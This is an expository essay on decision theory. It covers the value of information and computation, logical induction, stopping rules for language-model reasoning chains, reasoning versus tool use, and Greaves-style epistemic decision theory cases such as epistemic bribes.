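Conditionality is more secure than Good's rule because it assumes less, but it is harder to use. The agent needs a mechanism that responds to the answer and that she cannot override once she has changed her mind. If no such mechanism exists, she has to work out what she would actually do after looking and score that behaviour by her present credences. That calculation is worth doing when the following signs are present.

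| Warning sign | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She may not be able to tell exactly what she has learned | Blank clock | Use an instrument with distinct readings, or bet without looking |
| She is certain that looking will raise her credence in a claim | Sandalwood wall | Choose first, or count only how things appear as evidence |
| She may overreact or misread | Weather report | Compare the chance of error with the break-even point, or leave an order |
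| Her later choice is evidence about the state | Open Newcomb box | Score whole policies, and look only if she will keep to the best one |
| She gives extra weight to bad outcomes and the evidence is weak | Allais lotteries | Check whether she would switch to an option she now ranks lower |
| Evidence would widen her range of credences | Two urns | Settle the bet in advance, or ignore the evidence |
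| Her model gives infinitely many observations a probability of zero each | Equal chance for every whole number | Replace the model with a finite one |
| Other people will know that she has looked | Used car | Include their reactions, or look in secret |
| Knowing would be unpleasant or would spoil an option | Detective novel | Subtract the loss from the value of a better choice |

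## Deciding whether to think longer

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent has already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. But Good's theorem ought to cover thinking as well as gathering evidence, since an agent that works something out before choosing should expect to choose at least as well as one that doesn't.

The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as confident in a conclusion as in any claim that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a credence of zero. Either way the agent is certain before doing any arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't change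 its choice and has no value, however much money depends on the digit.

Real agents can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will print. They may not have seen the input, in which case they need to observe something. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work through the program. Garrabrant and colleagues call the second case *logical uncertainty*, and an agent can reduce it just by thinking.

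### Credences that change through thought

In 1950 Good proposed that a limited reasoner's credences should meet a weaker condition than full coherence. He later called such credences "dynamic", because they can change without new evidence. A chess player may become more confident that she is winning as she works through the moves, although nothing on the board has changed.

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 how weak the condition should be. One standard argument for coherence is that incoherent credences lead an agent to accept bets that lose money in every possible world. Hacking proposed counting every world the agent has not yet ruled out, including logically impossible ones. Suppose a student is halfway through a truth table for a formula that is a logical truth, and her credence in it is 0.7. For 80p, she sells a bet that pays £1 if the formula is true. She is certain to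 lose 20p, but she isn't irrational, because she has not yet ruled out the worlds in which the formula is false.

In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) extends this idea to learning. A proof and an observation both eliminate worlds, so Good's theorem applies to both. If reasoning lowers the agent's utility by *r*, she ought to reason whenever *r* is less than the expected improvement in her later choice. This answers the worry that Hacking's view excuses laziness. We can fairly criticise a logic teacher who is unsure of an elementary law, because she could check it in a moment, but the same doubt may be reasonable in a beginner.

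Pettigrew's conditions still allow some strange credences. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π could be 90% confident that it is a 7, because she has not ruled out the worlds where it is a 7 or the worlds where it isn't. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) offer a different repair. They model one mind as having several sets of credences for different choices, with "obvious" logical facts becoming available in batches as the agent's attention shifts.

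### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues want an agent to have sensible credences before a proof arrives. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if true, and the agent's credence as the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow program outputs new theorems day by day, and traders try to profit from mistakes in the prices. One trader might buy shares in both a sentence and its negation whenever the two prices add up to less than $1, without knowing what the sentence means. Another might buy a share whenever its price falls below 40 cents and sell when it rises above 60, which would earn money forever if the price kept crossing both levels.

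The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor has several attractive properties:

- Its credence in each sentence settles down, and the final credences are consistent with one another.
- If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to trust them, often long before anyone could check them individually.
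- If the late digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, its credence that a given late digit is a 7 approaches 10%.
- It learns what its own credences are without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying this to a program playing a game with an unfamiliar program. The first program could assign a probability to the sentence "the other will cooperate" and revise that probability while it searches for a proof.

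Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it pools more traders and finds prices at which the pool can make at most a tiny profit. They say it is not meant for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". Even a faster version would have a problem with deadlines, because no computable formula can predict how long it will take for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Such a formula would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question, so when a decision depends on a single digit of π, it goes on pricing every other sentence too.

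### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who worked on game-playing programs in the late 1980s, gave the agent rough estimates of what each calculation might show instead of ideal credences. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved.

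For example, suppose option A is worth 10 and the agent estimates option B at 9. A calculation will show that B is worth either 6 or 12, with equal chance. Without the calculation, the agent takes A and gets 10. With it, the agent takes B for 12 half the time and otherwise keeps A:

gain from thinking = (12 + 10)/2 − 10 = 1

Thinking is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from delay is less than 1. If that loss is 0.6, the value of computation is 0.4. If the possible results were 8.5 and 9.5, the agent would gain nothing from the calculation, because it would take A in both cases. If they were 0 and 18, it would gain 4.

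The sum is the same as for the value of information, except that the agent gets the answer from its own working.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this approach to choose which lines of play a program should examine in the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions by the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which lines to examine.

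The Othello program valued each step as if it were the last, an assumption that Russell and Wefald showed does not hold in general. It fails for the same reason as one-step lookahead in the tiger problem. Suppose the calculation about B has two parts, each of which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. The first part raises or lowers the estimate of B by 1, and the second by 2. After the first part, B can at best equal A, so that part has no value by itself and the agent does not start. But the agent could do the first part and continue only if B reaches 10. The second part would then show B to be worth 8 or 12, for an average gain of 1. On average, the whole plan gains 0.5 and loses 0.3 to calculation, so the agent should have started.

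### Choosing computations in sequence

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of computations as a decision problem of its own. Each state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, with a penalty of *c*, or stop and take the option that currently looks best.

They prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also keeps computing. The one-step rule can therefore err only by stopping too early. If the rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach later, stopping now is best.

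They also prove a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile:

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ *c*

In the two-part example, perfect information about B is worth 0.5 and each part reduces the payoff by 0.2, so the limit is 2.5 parts. The best plan uses 1.5 parts on average.

This limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation reduces the agent's final reward by a suitable amount, the best policy is to simulate the second option until its successes and failures differ by two. Whenever they are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again two simulations later, so the agent has about a 0.03% chance of still being undecided after 20. By then it may have lost more reward to simulating than the decision was worth. But it can't recover that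 loss, and it knows no more than it did at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is.

What an agent should think about can also depend on options whose value it already knows. In another of their examples, option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and each option's two values are equally likely. Investigating an option reveals its value but reduces the payoff by 0.2. With only these two options, investigating option 1 first raises the expected payoff by 0.05, while investigating option 2 first raises it by 0.0125. Adding a third option that is certainly worth 1 increases these gains to 0.1375 and 0.20, so the agent should now start with option 2. The order changes because the agent can fall back on the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25.

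Many game-playing programs instead chose which moves to simulate by using formulas designed for slot-machine gamblers. These formulas avoid machines that seem to pay badly, because every trial uses real money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the formulas have no rule for when to stop simulating and move. Hay and colleagues' approximate rules did better than the standard gambler's formula, both in single choices and in Go.

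### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. This calculation is itself a computation, so an agent could also ask whether it is worth the resources it uses. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that optimal metareasoning creates a heavy computational burden one level up, which would need another reasoner to manage, and so on.

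The regress matters when thinking has little net value. Suppose the calculation about B has a net value of 0.1 after subtracting 0.9 for the time and effort it takes. An agent that loses 0.2 by deciding whether to do the calculation would have done better to take A immediately, and better still to start calculating right away.

The one-step rule takes little computation to apply, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that it has outperformed using no metareasoning. A designer can also set a fixed time limit for choosing computations and count that time toward the total. A third approach is for the agent to learn in advance a rule for choosing computations. In *Learning to select computations*, the agent learns this rule in a decision problem whose states are its beliefs and whose actions are computations. Learning may take a lot of computation, but the agent can use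 the rule in thousands of later decisions, though it may work badly on problems unlike those it was learned from.

All three approaches end the regress with a step the agent takes without asking whether it is worthwhile. Good's standard of "Type II rationality" requires the best decision after allowing for the time and effort of thinking. It is more useful to someone judging an agent from outside than to the agent itself. The same is true of Pettigrew's condition, because the student would have to reason to find out whether she was obliged to reason.

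### Whether language models think for too long

Many language models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each *token*, a word or part of a word, takes time and costs money. Developers can try to train a model to reason more briefly, or they can add a separate stopping rule. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes routing from early exit. Routing uses the question alone to decide whether the model should reason at length. Early exit uses signs such as the model's confidence to decide when to end the chain.

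Some evidence favors cutting chains of reasoning short. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. Work from 2025 found that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones. Reasoning models also tend to reason at great length about simple problems and too little about complex ones. On trivial problems, they may write tens or hundreds of times as much text as models that don't reason first, for a marginal gain in accuracy.

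But hard problems lead to both longer chains and more mistakes, so these patterns could appear even if extra reasoning never spoiled an answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two effects. They gave small reasoning models problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they made the model answer on a separate branch, while the original chain carried on undisturbed. Their formula for the value of continuing is a version of the value of computation:

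value of continuing = probability that the final answer will be correct − probability that the answer available now is correct − cost of the extra tokens

To decide whether to keep thinking, a model needs to compare the chance that its final answer will be correct with the chance that its current answer is correct. Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second. Ignoring token use, the model should stop the first chain and continue the second.

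Zhou and colleagues then split the change in accuracy among unfinished chains into two parts, in percentage points:

| Model and range of tokens | Change in accuracy of unfinished chains | Due to changed answers | Due to which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 2,048 to 4,096 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, 2,048 to 4,096 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,096 to 16,384 | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

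Accuracy fell because the chains that finished early were mostly correct, which left the harder problems. Answers in the chains still running improved, though in the last row the gain from changed answers is uncertain (95% interval −4.4 to +21.8). Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all but one of their other tests, which covered six models and a second set of problems. In the exception, accuracy among the unfinished chains rose.

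Extra reasoning sometimes spoils a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the smaller model already had the right answer and ran four fresh continuations from each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Because every answer started out right, the test could measure only the harm from continuing. When the answer might be wrong, the decision whether to continue must also account for cases where more reasoning would correct it.

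The model's current answer can be just as misleading. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false hint.

Zhou and colleagues used the correct answers to stop each chain at its best point, which shows the most that better stopping could achieve. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the larger one, with 39% fewer tokens. These models could therefore have stopped much sooner, but usually lost little accuracy by continuing.

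In practice, a stopping rule has to work without access to the correct answers. Of the 44 versions tested on the smaller model, none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One rule, which stops when successive answers agree, cut the average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625 but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. It would be worth using only if saving 1,000 tokens mattered more than losing about 10 percentage points of accuracy.

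These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters working on mathematics problems with definite answers, and they may not hold for much larger models on tasks that take hours. The type of question may matter too. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) looks for the least reasoning that produces a correct answer, then tracks what happens as the model keeps reasoning, mainly on questions that include images. It compares multiple-choice questions with free-form ones. The comparison matters because a guess among four choices is right a quarter of the time, so a model that later abandons a correct choice may never have had a good reason for choosing it.

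### Reasoning and tool use on one scale

A language model can often look something up or run a program instead of thinking longer. *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating internal reasoning and external tools as equivalent "epistemic tools". In this account, reasoning draws on knowledge stored in the model, external tools supply what the model lacks, and an agent behaves optimally when it uses external tools only for knowledge it doesn't have. An agent that reasons without the knowledge it needs makes things up, while one that looks up what it already knows wastes time.

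The proposal is right that a model should weigh thinking and looking things up in a single decision, because the same calculation gives the value of each. But the two are not interchangeable, because a model that has not seen today's share price cannot find it by thinking. External tools can also change the world. Wang and colleagues count clicking a button as using an external tool, and that click might place an order.

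Wang and colleagues also assume that all knowledge, internal and external, is accurate, which removes the main reason to check an existing belief. Suppose a model is 90% confident that it remembers a fact correctly, a wrong answer loses 20 points, and a lookup loses 1. A reliable lookup prevents an expected loss of 2 points, so the model should check.

Wang and colleagues advise training agents to reach their goals with as few external calls as possible. They concede that this can lead to overthinking and may overlook more efficient external solutions. Under this rule, a Tetris player would have to turn a piece in her head even when turning it on the screen is quicker. Likewise, a model that multiplies two long numbers in writing may use hundreds of tokens to avoid one call to a calculator. Their claim that each task needs a fixed minimum of effort, divided between internal and external sources,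 doesn't fit the multiplication example, because the total effort depends on which source the model uses.

An agent deciding whether to think longer should compare the net value of each available step, internal or external. An observation can make a whole branch of reasoning unnecessary. For example, a robot that is planning a route through a building and can't open doors should check whether a door is open before working out what to do in the rooms behind it.

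## Choosing a degree of belief when believing affects the facts

In the examples so far, looking and thinking changed an agent's credences but not the facts those credences were about. Some beliefs do affect the facts. A candidate who expects to fail an interview may fail because that expectation makes her come across badly. She cannot simply match her credence to her chance of success, because that chance depends on her credence.

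*Epistemic decision theory* treats adopting credences in such cases as an act and scores it only by how accurate the credences turn out to be, not by other benefits such as getting the job. People can rarely choose their credences directly, but as Carr points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, an outside judge can still use the theory to evaluate credences that nobody chose.

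### Why accuracy usually favours conditionalization

The usual measure of accuracy is the squared gap between credence and truth, as in the horse race, called the quadratic rule or Brier score. Here it has a minus sign, so the highest possible score is 0, for perfect accuracy. Scores for several propositions are added together.

Suppose an agent has a credence of *p* in some proposition and wonders how well a credence of *q* would do. By her present lights:

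expected score of q = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so she expects her own credence to score best, as a proper scoring rule requires. If her credence is 0.7, she expects it to score −0.21 and certainty to score −0.30. A rule that used the plain gap instead of its square would not be proper, because she would expect −0.42 from her own credence and −0.30 from certainty, and so would want to become certain without any new evidence.

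Greaves and Wallace rely on propriety in their defence of conditionalization. For example, suppose Ben is about to hear whether the die under Ann's cup shows an even or odd number. If he plans to conditionalize, his credence in a six will go to 1/3 or 0, and he expects to score −0.111. If he plans to overreact to "even" by raising his credence to 1/2, he expects −0.125. If he plans to ignore the report and stay at 1/6, he expects −0.139.

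The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives the general result from propriety. Ben's old credences given each report are themselves a set of credences, so they have the best expected score when Ben uses them to calculate it. Conditionalizing is therefore the best plan overall.

The standard argument that credences should obey the laws of probability appeals instead to dominance. As Briggs and Pettigrew explain in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, for any credences that break those laws, some others that obey them are more accurate whatever happens. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, give the example of a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. He will score −0.52 whatever the weather, while a credence of 0.5 in each would score −0.50.

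Both arguments assume that the facts stay the same whichever credences the agent adopts. Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) and tested several versions of the theory on five cases.

### Greaves's five cases

In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is *q*, her chance of getting it is 1 − q. Adopting *q* has an expected score of:

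−(1 − q)(1 − q)² − q × q² = −(1 − q)³ − q³

This is −1 when *q* is 0 or 1 and peaks at −0.25 when *q* is 1/2. That value of *q* is also the only *fixed point*, meaning a credence that is still correct once Alice takes its effects into account.

In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps. If his credence that he will succeed is *q*, his chance of success is also *q*, so the expected score is:

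−q(1 − q)² − (1 − q)q² = −q(1 − q)

The score is highest, at 0, when *q* is 0 or 1 and lowest, at −0.25, when *q* is 1/2. Certainty of falling does as well as certainty of landing, because the score measures only accuracy. Every credence is a fixed point here, since Bob's chances will match whichever one he adopts. Greaves was drawn both to allowing any credence for that reason and to requiring certainty, because only certainty guarantees a perfect match with the truth.

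*Imps* is the hardest case. Emily can see a child on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *q*, each of the ten has a 1 − *q*/2 chance of coming out to play. Emily has to choose a credence that the first child is there and, for each of the other ten, a credence that the child will come out.

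If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each summerhouse child has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each of them is then 1/2, which gives a total score of 0 − 10 × 0.25 = −2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can be certain of that too, so she is wrong about one child and right about ten, and scores −1. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate the options in between, which score −(1 + 3q − 1.5q²), where *q* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. The score falls steadily as *q* rises, so by this measure she should be certain that there is no child there.

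Greaves calls this offer an *epistemic bribe*, and on the ordinary view of rationality Emily should refuse it. With *n* children in the summerhouse, she scores −n/4 if she believes her eyes and −1 if she denies that the child is there, so accepting the bribe gives her a better score whenever *n* is greater than four.

In the other two cases, the agent's credence is evidence about a fact but doesn't cause it. *Embezzlement* resembles Newcomb's problem. A witness has conclusive proof that a colleague is guilty. The colleague predicted how confident she would be of his guilt, and the higher his prediction, the more likely he was to scramble some files that she has since read. Doubting his guilt would be evidence that the files are sound, but it wouldn't affect whether they are. In *Arrogance*, Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks that people who are sure they aren't arrogant usually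 are arrogant, so his credence that he is arrogant, given that he ends up with credence *x* that he is, is 1 − *x*.

### Where each version of the theory fails

An evidential version of epistemic decision theory scores a credence by what adopting it would indicate, and a causal version scores it by what adopting it would cause. A deliberational version is also causal, but the agent treats her own leanings as evidence while deliberating. She settles on a credence only if it still scores best after she accounts for what choosing it would indicate.

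The table gives the recommended credence in each case, assuming there are more than four files and the colleague is a perfect predictor.

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Disputed |
| Embezzlement (colleague's guilt) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | Whatever Dean starts with | 1/2 | 1/2 |
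| Imps (child in plain view) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evidential version fails in Embezzlement because it counts good news about the files as a benefit of denying the colleague's guilt. It favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. The causal version fails in Arrogance. If Dean starts with a credence of 0.2 that he is arrogant, 0.2 scores best under a proper scoring rule, because he can't change whether he is arrogant. But once he notices that he has settled on 0.2, his evidence suggests 0.8. Under the deliberational version, he can settle only on 1/2. This version also does better than the causal one in Embezzlement, because the witness's certainty of guilt leads her to conclude that the files are scrambled and to stop trusting them.

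None of this helps Emily. Her credence causes the summerhouse children to come out as well as indicating that they will, so the evidential and causal scores agree. Further deliberation changes nothing either, since she already knows exactly how the children will respond to each credence. On any version that scores the act of adopting a credence by the accuracy it produces, she should take the bribe, at least if only the eleven propositions about individual children count.

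### Judging the credence separately from the choice

Konek and Levinstein reply that Emily's case involves two evaluations, one of the act of adopting certain credences and one of the state of having them. Acts are good if they make the world fit the agent's desires, while beliefs are good if they fit the world. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record.

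To evaluate an act, an agent weights each possible world by her credence that it would be actual if she performed the act. To evaluate a state, she weights each world by her current credence in it, whichever state she is evaluating. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, so all eleven children are outside.

| Credences | Score as a description of how things now are | Expected score if she switched to them |
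|---|---|---|
| 0 in the visible child, 1 in each of the others | −1 | −1 (no switch) |
| 1 in all eleven children | 0 | −5 |
| 1 in the visible child, 1/2 in each of the others | −2.5 | −2.5 |

A credence of 1 in each of the eleven children best describes how things are. Emily can recognise this, even though adopting those credences would send the summerhouse children back to their dice and lower her expected score to −5. Konek and Levinstein count an agent as epistemically irrational if she prefers, or given her evidence ought to prefer, some other state to her own. Emily is therefore irrational if she takes the bribe. Alice is irrational at any credence except 1/2, and Bob is rational at every credence.

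This reply depends heavily on an extra principle. Under a proper scoring rule, any agent with coherent credences expects those credences to score best, and this includes Emily after the bribe. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she expects to score a perfect 0. To avoid this, Konek and Levinstein require an agent who knows the chances to use them to estimate accuracy when her own credences disagree. They argue that the corrected estimates have higher expected accuracy under every chance function compatible with the evidence. A critic could answer that this principle already gives evidence priority over belief, which is part of what the appeal to accuracy was meant to explain. Konek and Levinstein concede that the principle isn't fully general, because an agent might be able to gain accuracy by forming false beliefs about the chances themselves.

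Their account also implies that an agent is sometimes irrational whatever she believes. Suppose Alice is guaranteed to get a promotion if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2, and guaranteed not to get it otherwise. If her credence is below 1/2, she should prefer to be certain that she will get it. Otherwise, she should prefer to be certain that she won't. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and point to a similar problem in practical choice, where a person must press one of two buttons and the one she likes less always pays more.

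Another objection is that this kind of rationality no longer looks like a means to accuracy, since it requires Emily to forgo accuracy she could have had. In reply, they compare the case to giving a present. Someone who wants to give his partner a present she wants could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want them. The socks would match her desires perfectly, but a good present fits the desires she already has.

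The reply does not change the calculation for someone modelling Emily's decision. Konek and Levinstein agree that if she wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is the better act. They class this as a practical judgement, like the judgement that building a particle collider would improve our beliefs about physics. They also point out that "adopting a credence of 0" may not describe the act precisely enough. Emily might have two ways of getting herself to deny that the child is there, and the summerhouse children might respond to only one of them. The modeller should therefore treat the process that produces the belief as the action, and the belief as one of its results.

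### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson challenge how the scores are calculated. The score of −1 counts only eleven propositions, but Emily's credences in those commit her to credences in many others. If she takes the bribe, for example, she must have a credence of 0 in "the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not", which will be true. She also becomes more accurate about some compound propositions, such as "the first two summerhouse children both come out", where her credence rises from 1/4 to 1 and is correct.

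They propose scoring all of these propositions. There are 2,048 combinations of children who might be outside, and every proposition about the children is true in some set of these combinations. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, under the quadratic rule, whichever credences do better on the 2,048 combinations also do better on the full set of propositions. The sum is then short:

- If Emily believes her eyes, she has a credence of 1/1,024 in each of the combinations that include the visible child. One of these is true, and she scores −1,023/1,024, or about −0.999.
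- If she takes the bribe, she has a credence of 1 in a false combination and 0 in the true one, and scores −2.

By this measure the bribe makes her about twice as inaccurate, and it never makes her more accurate overall, however many summerhouse children are added. After taking it she is completely wrong about exactly half of all the propositions, which is as inaccurate as coherent credences can be. Joyce and Weatherson extend the result to any proper rule that meets three mild conditions, one of which is that it treats a proposition and its negation alike.

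The wider measure also has support from cases other than Emily's. Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 0.75 that a storm will come on Wednesday and 0.25 that it will come on Thursday, while another is certain that there will be no storm. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, the first forecaster gets −1.125 and the second gets −1, so the one who ruled out the storm does better, which seems wrong. If we instead score the three possibilities (Wednesday, Thursday and no storm), the first does better, with −1.125 against −2.

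However, the calculation for Emily compares only credences of 0 and 1 in the visible child. Suppose she adopts a credence of *y* and matches her other credences to the chances. Her expected score over the 2,048 combinations is:

−1 − A(2y² − 4y + 1), where A = (1 − y + y²/2)¹⁰

This gives −2 when *y* is 0 and −0.9990 when *y* is 1, as before, but −0.9941 when *y* is 0.4. Emily therefore does best if she thinks it slightly more likely than not that the child she is looking at isn't there. The gain is tiny, but to get it she has to believe against her evidence. Full belief in the visible child scores best when there are one or two children in the summerhouse, but some doubt scores better when there are three or more.

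Joyce and Weatherson concede that smaller bribes can improve an agent's expected accuracy. In their example, an agent has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, both equal to the chances. Raising the 0.9 to 0.91 would make the other proposition certain and improve her expected score on the two from −0.34 to −0.09. They doubt that anyone could accept such an offer, and they find it less obvious that accepting it would be irrational. They say they are defending only the rule of having the credences that best track the truth now, not a rule of causing oneself to be accurate. Their position is therefore close to Konek and Levinstein's.

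A more radical way to block the trade is to forbid all trades of accuracy in one belief for accuracy in others. Selim Berker holds that a belief's effect on the truth of other beliefs is irrelevant to whether it is justified. Joyce and Weatherson reply that this would also protect from criticism the forecaster with a credence of 0.4 in both rain and no rain, because moving to 0.5 in each would improve his total score but make his credence in the false proposition less accurate.

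### Belief downloaders

In *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, Schwarz (2022) doubts that Emily's influence on the other children is what makes the bribe objectionable. He compares her with a character devised by the philosopher David Christensen, a man with an amateur interest in fish who meets an expert at a party. The man has a device that finds a point on which they disagree and replaces his belief with the expert's. Using it seems acceptable, even though he has seen no new evidence about fish.

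Replacing a single belief would leave the man confused. If he loses the belief that emperor angelfish have green stripes but keeps the belief that they have either green stripes or orange legs, he will conclude that they have orange legs. Schwarz therefore supposes that the device restores consistency, even if this means removing some true beliefs and adding others to compensate. As in Emily's case, the man gives up some true beliefs to gain more true ones. Using the device would still seem acceptable even if it first listed the changes for him to confirm.

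Emily faces the same question about consistency. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, what does she make of seeming to see one? She might deny having the visual experience, but then her beliefs would clash with her experience, and no number of true beliefs about other children could remove that clash. Or she might come to believe that she has taken a drug that makes her hallucinate children. That would remove the clash but leave her certain of a falsehood she has never had any evidence for.

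The man at the party can regard his new beliefs about fish as probably true, because he knows where they came from. But he would lose this reason for trusting them if the device also made him forget using it, and some of the expert's beliefs could be false. Schwarz ends by arguing that believing one's senses work matters far more than any belief about fish, so true beliefs about ten children can't make up for losing it.

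Epistemic utility theory can accommodate such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of giving a belief about fundamental physics ten times the weight of one about blades of grass. But extra weight only raises the smallest bribe that Emily should accept. If the visible child counts *w* times as much as each of the others, denying the child scores −w and believing the child is there scores −n/4, so she should take the bribe when *n* is more than 4*w*. With a weight of 100, she should take it if there are more than 400 summerhouse children. To rule out every bribe, Schwarz would need the stronger claim that no number of other truths can compensate for denying the visible child.

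His diagnosis fits Imps well, because Emily has to deny what she sees. But it doesn't explain Leap, where nothing Bob sees conflicts with his credence and the whole difficulty comes from his influence on the result.

### What accepting the bribe would give up

Another option is to accept what the scores imply. Richard Pettigrew rejects Konek and Levinstein's reply and tries to explain away the intuition against the bribe. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that aiming at accuracy can make it rational to have incoherent credences. Carr presents Caie's argument with the example of a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence in succeeding is at most 0.5.

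If her credences in success and failure must add up to 1, the best she can do is 0.5 in each. She then succeeds and scores −0.5. But if she had a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, she would still succeed and would score −0.25.

The standard dominance argument is supposed to rule out credences of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, because credences of 0.75 and 0.25 are more accurate whether or not the agent succeeds.

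| Credences in success and failure | Score if she succeeds | Score if she fails | Score if she adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.125 | −1.125 | −1.125 |

The coherent credences score better in both of the middle columns. But if she adopts them she will fail, so the only score she can get from them is −1.125. The dominance argument compares credences in worlds where she doesn't have them.

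Carr thinks a case like Leap is a better test, because every option in the yoga student's case is unattractive. Suppose a different student's chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will, and her credence given this information is 0.5. If she conditionalizes, she stays at 0.5, but she would do better on both the evidential and the causal scores by moving to 0 or 1. Carr argues that staying at 0.5 is reasonable. The student might have good evidence, from experience or a brain scan, that she tends to stay unsure in such situations. Carr adds that what she has learned favours neither success nor failure, and that it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

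Separating acts from states helps less here than it did in Imps. James Joyce has compared the yoga student in Caie's kind of case to someone who takes a pill that makes her choose one box in Newcomb's problem. Taking the pill is rational, but choosing one box afterwards isn't. Carr replies that in the self-fulfilling case nothing is wrong with the state the student ends up in, because certainty of success is coherent and will prove correct. The only possible objection is to how she got there, so a theory can't both recommend the move and condemn it. Konek and Levinstein's account also can't explain why Bob shouldn't jump from 0.5 to 1 without new evidence, because it permits him to hold any credence.

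Scoring credences by their closeness to the chances instead of the truth would make every credence in Leap equally good. Carr objects that this still permits the student to abandon conditionalization, and that it gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose the chance will be 0.5 away from whatever credence she adopts, unless she adopts 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. Only 0.79 would get a perfect score, but nothing in her evidence supports that credence.

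Carr concludes that we have to choose between two ways of evaluating credences. If we score them by the accuracy they would have when someone adopts them, we can say that rational belief aims at the truth, but we must sometimes give up conditionalization and even coherence. If we keep the formula behind the standard proofs, we keep those rules but can no longer say that we should follow them because rational belief aims at the truth. Carr prefers to keep the rules.

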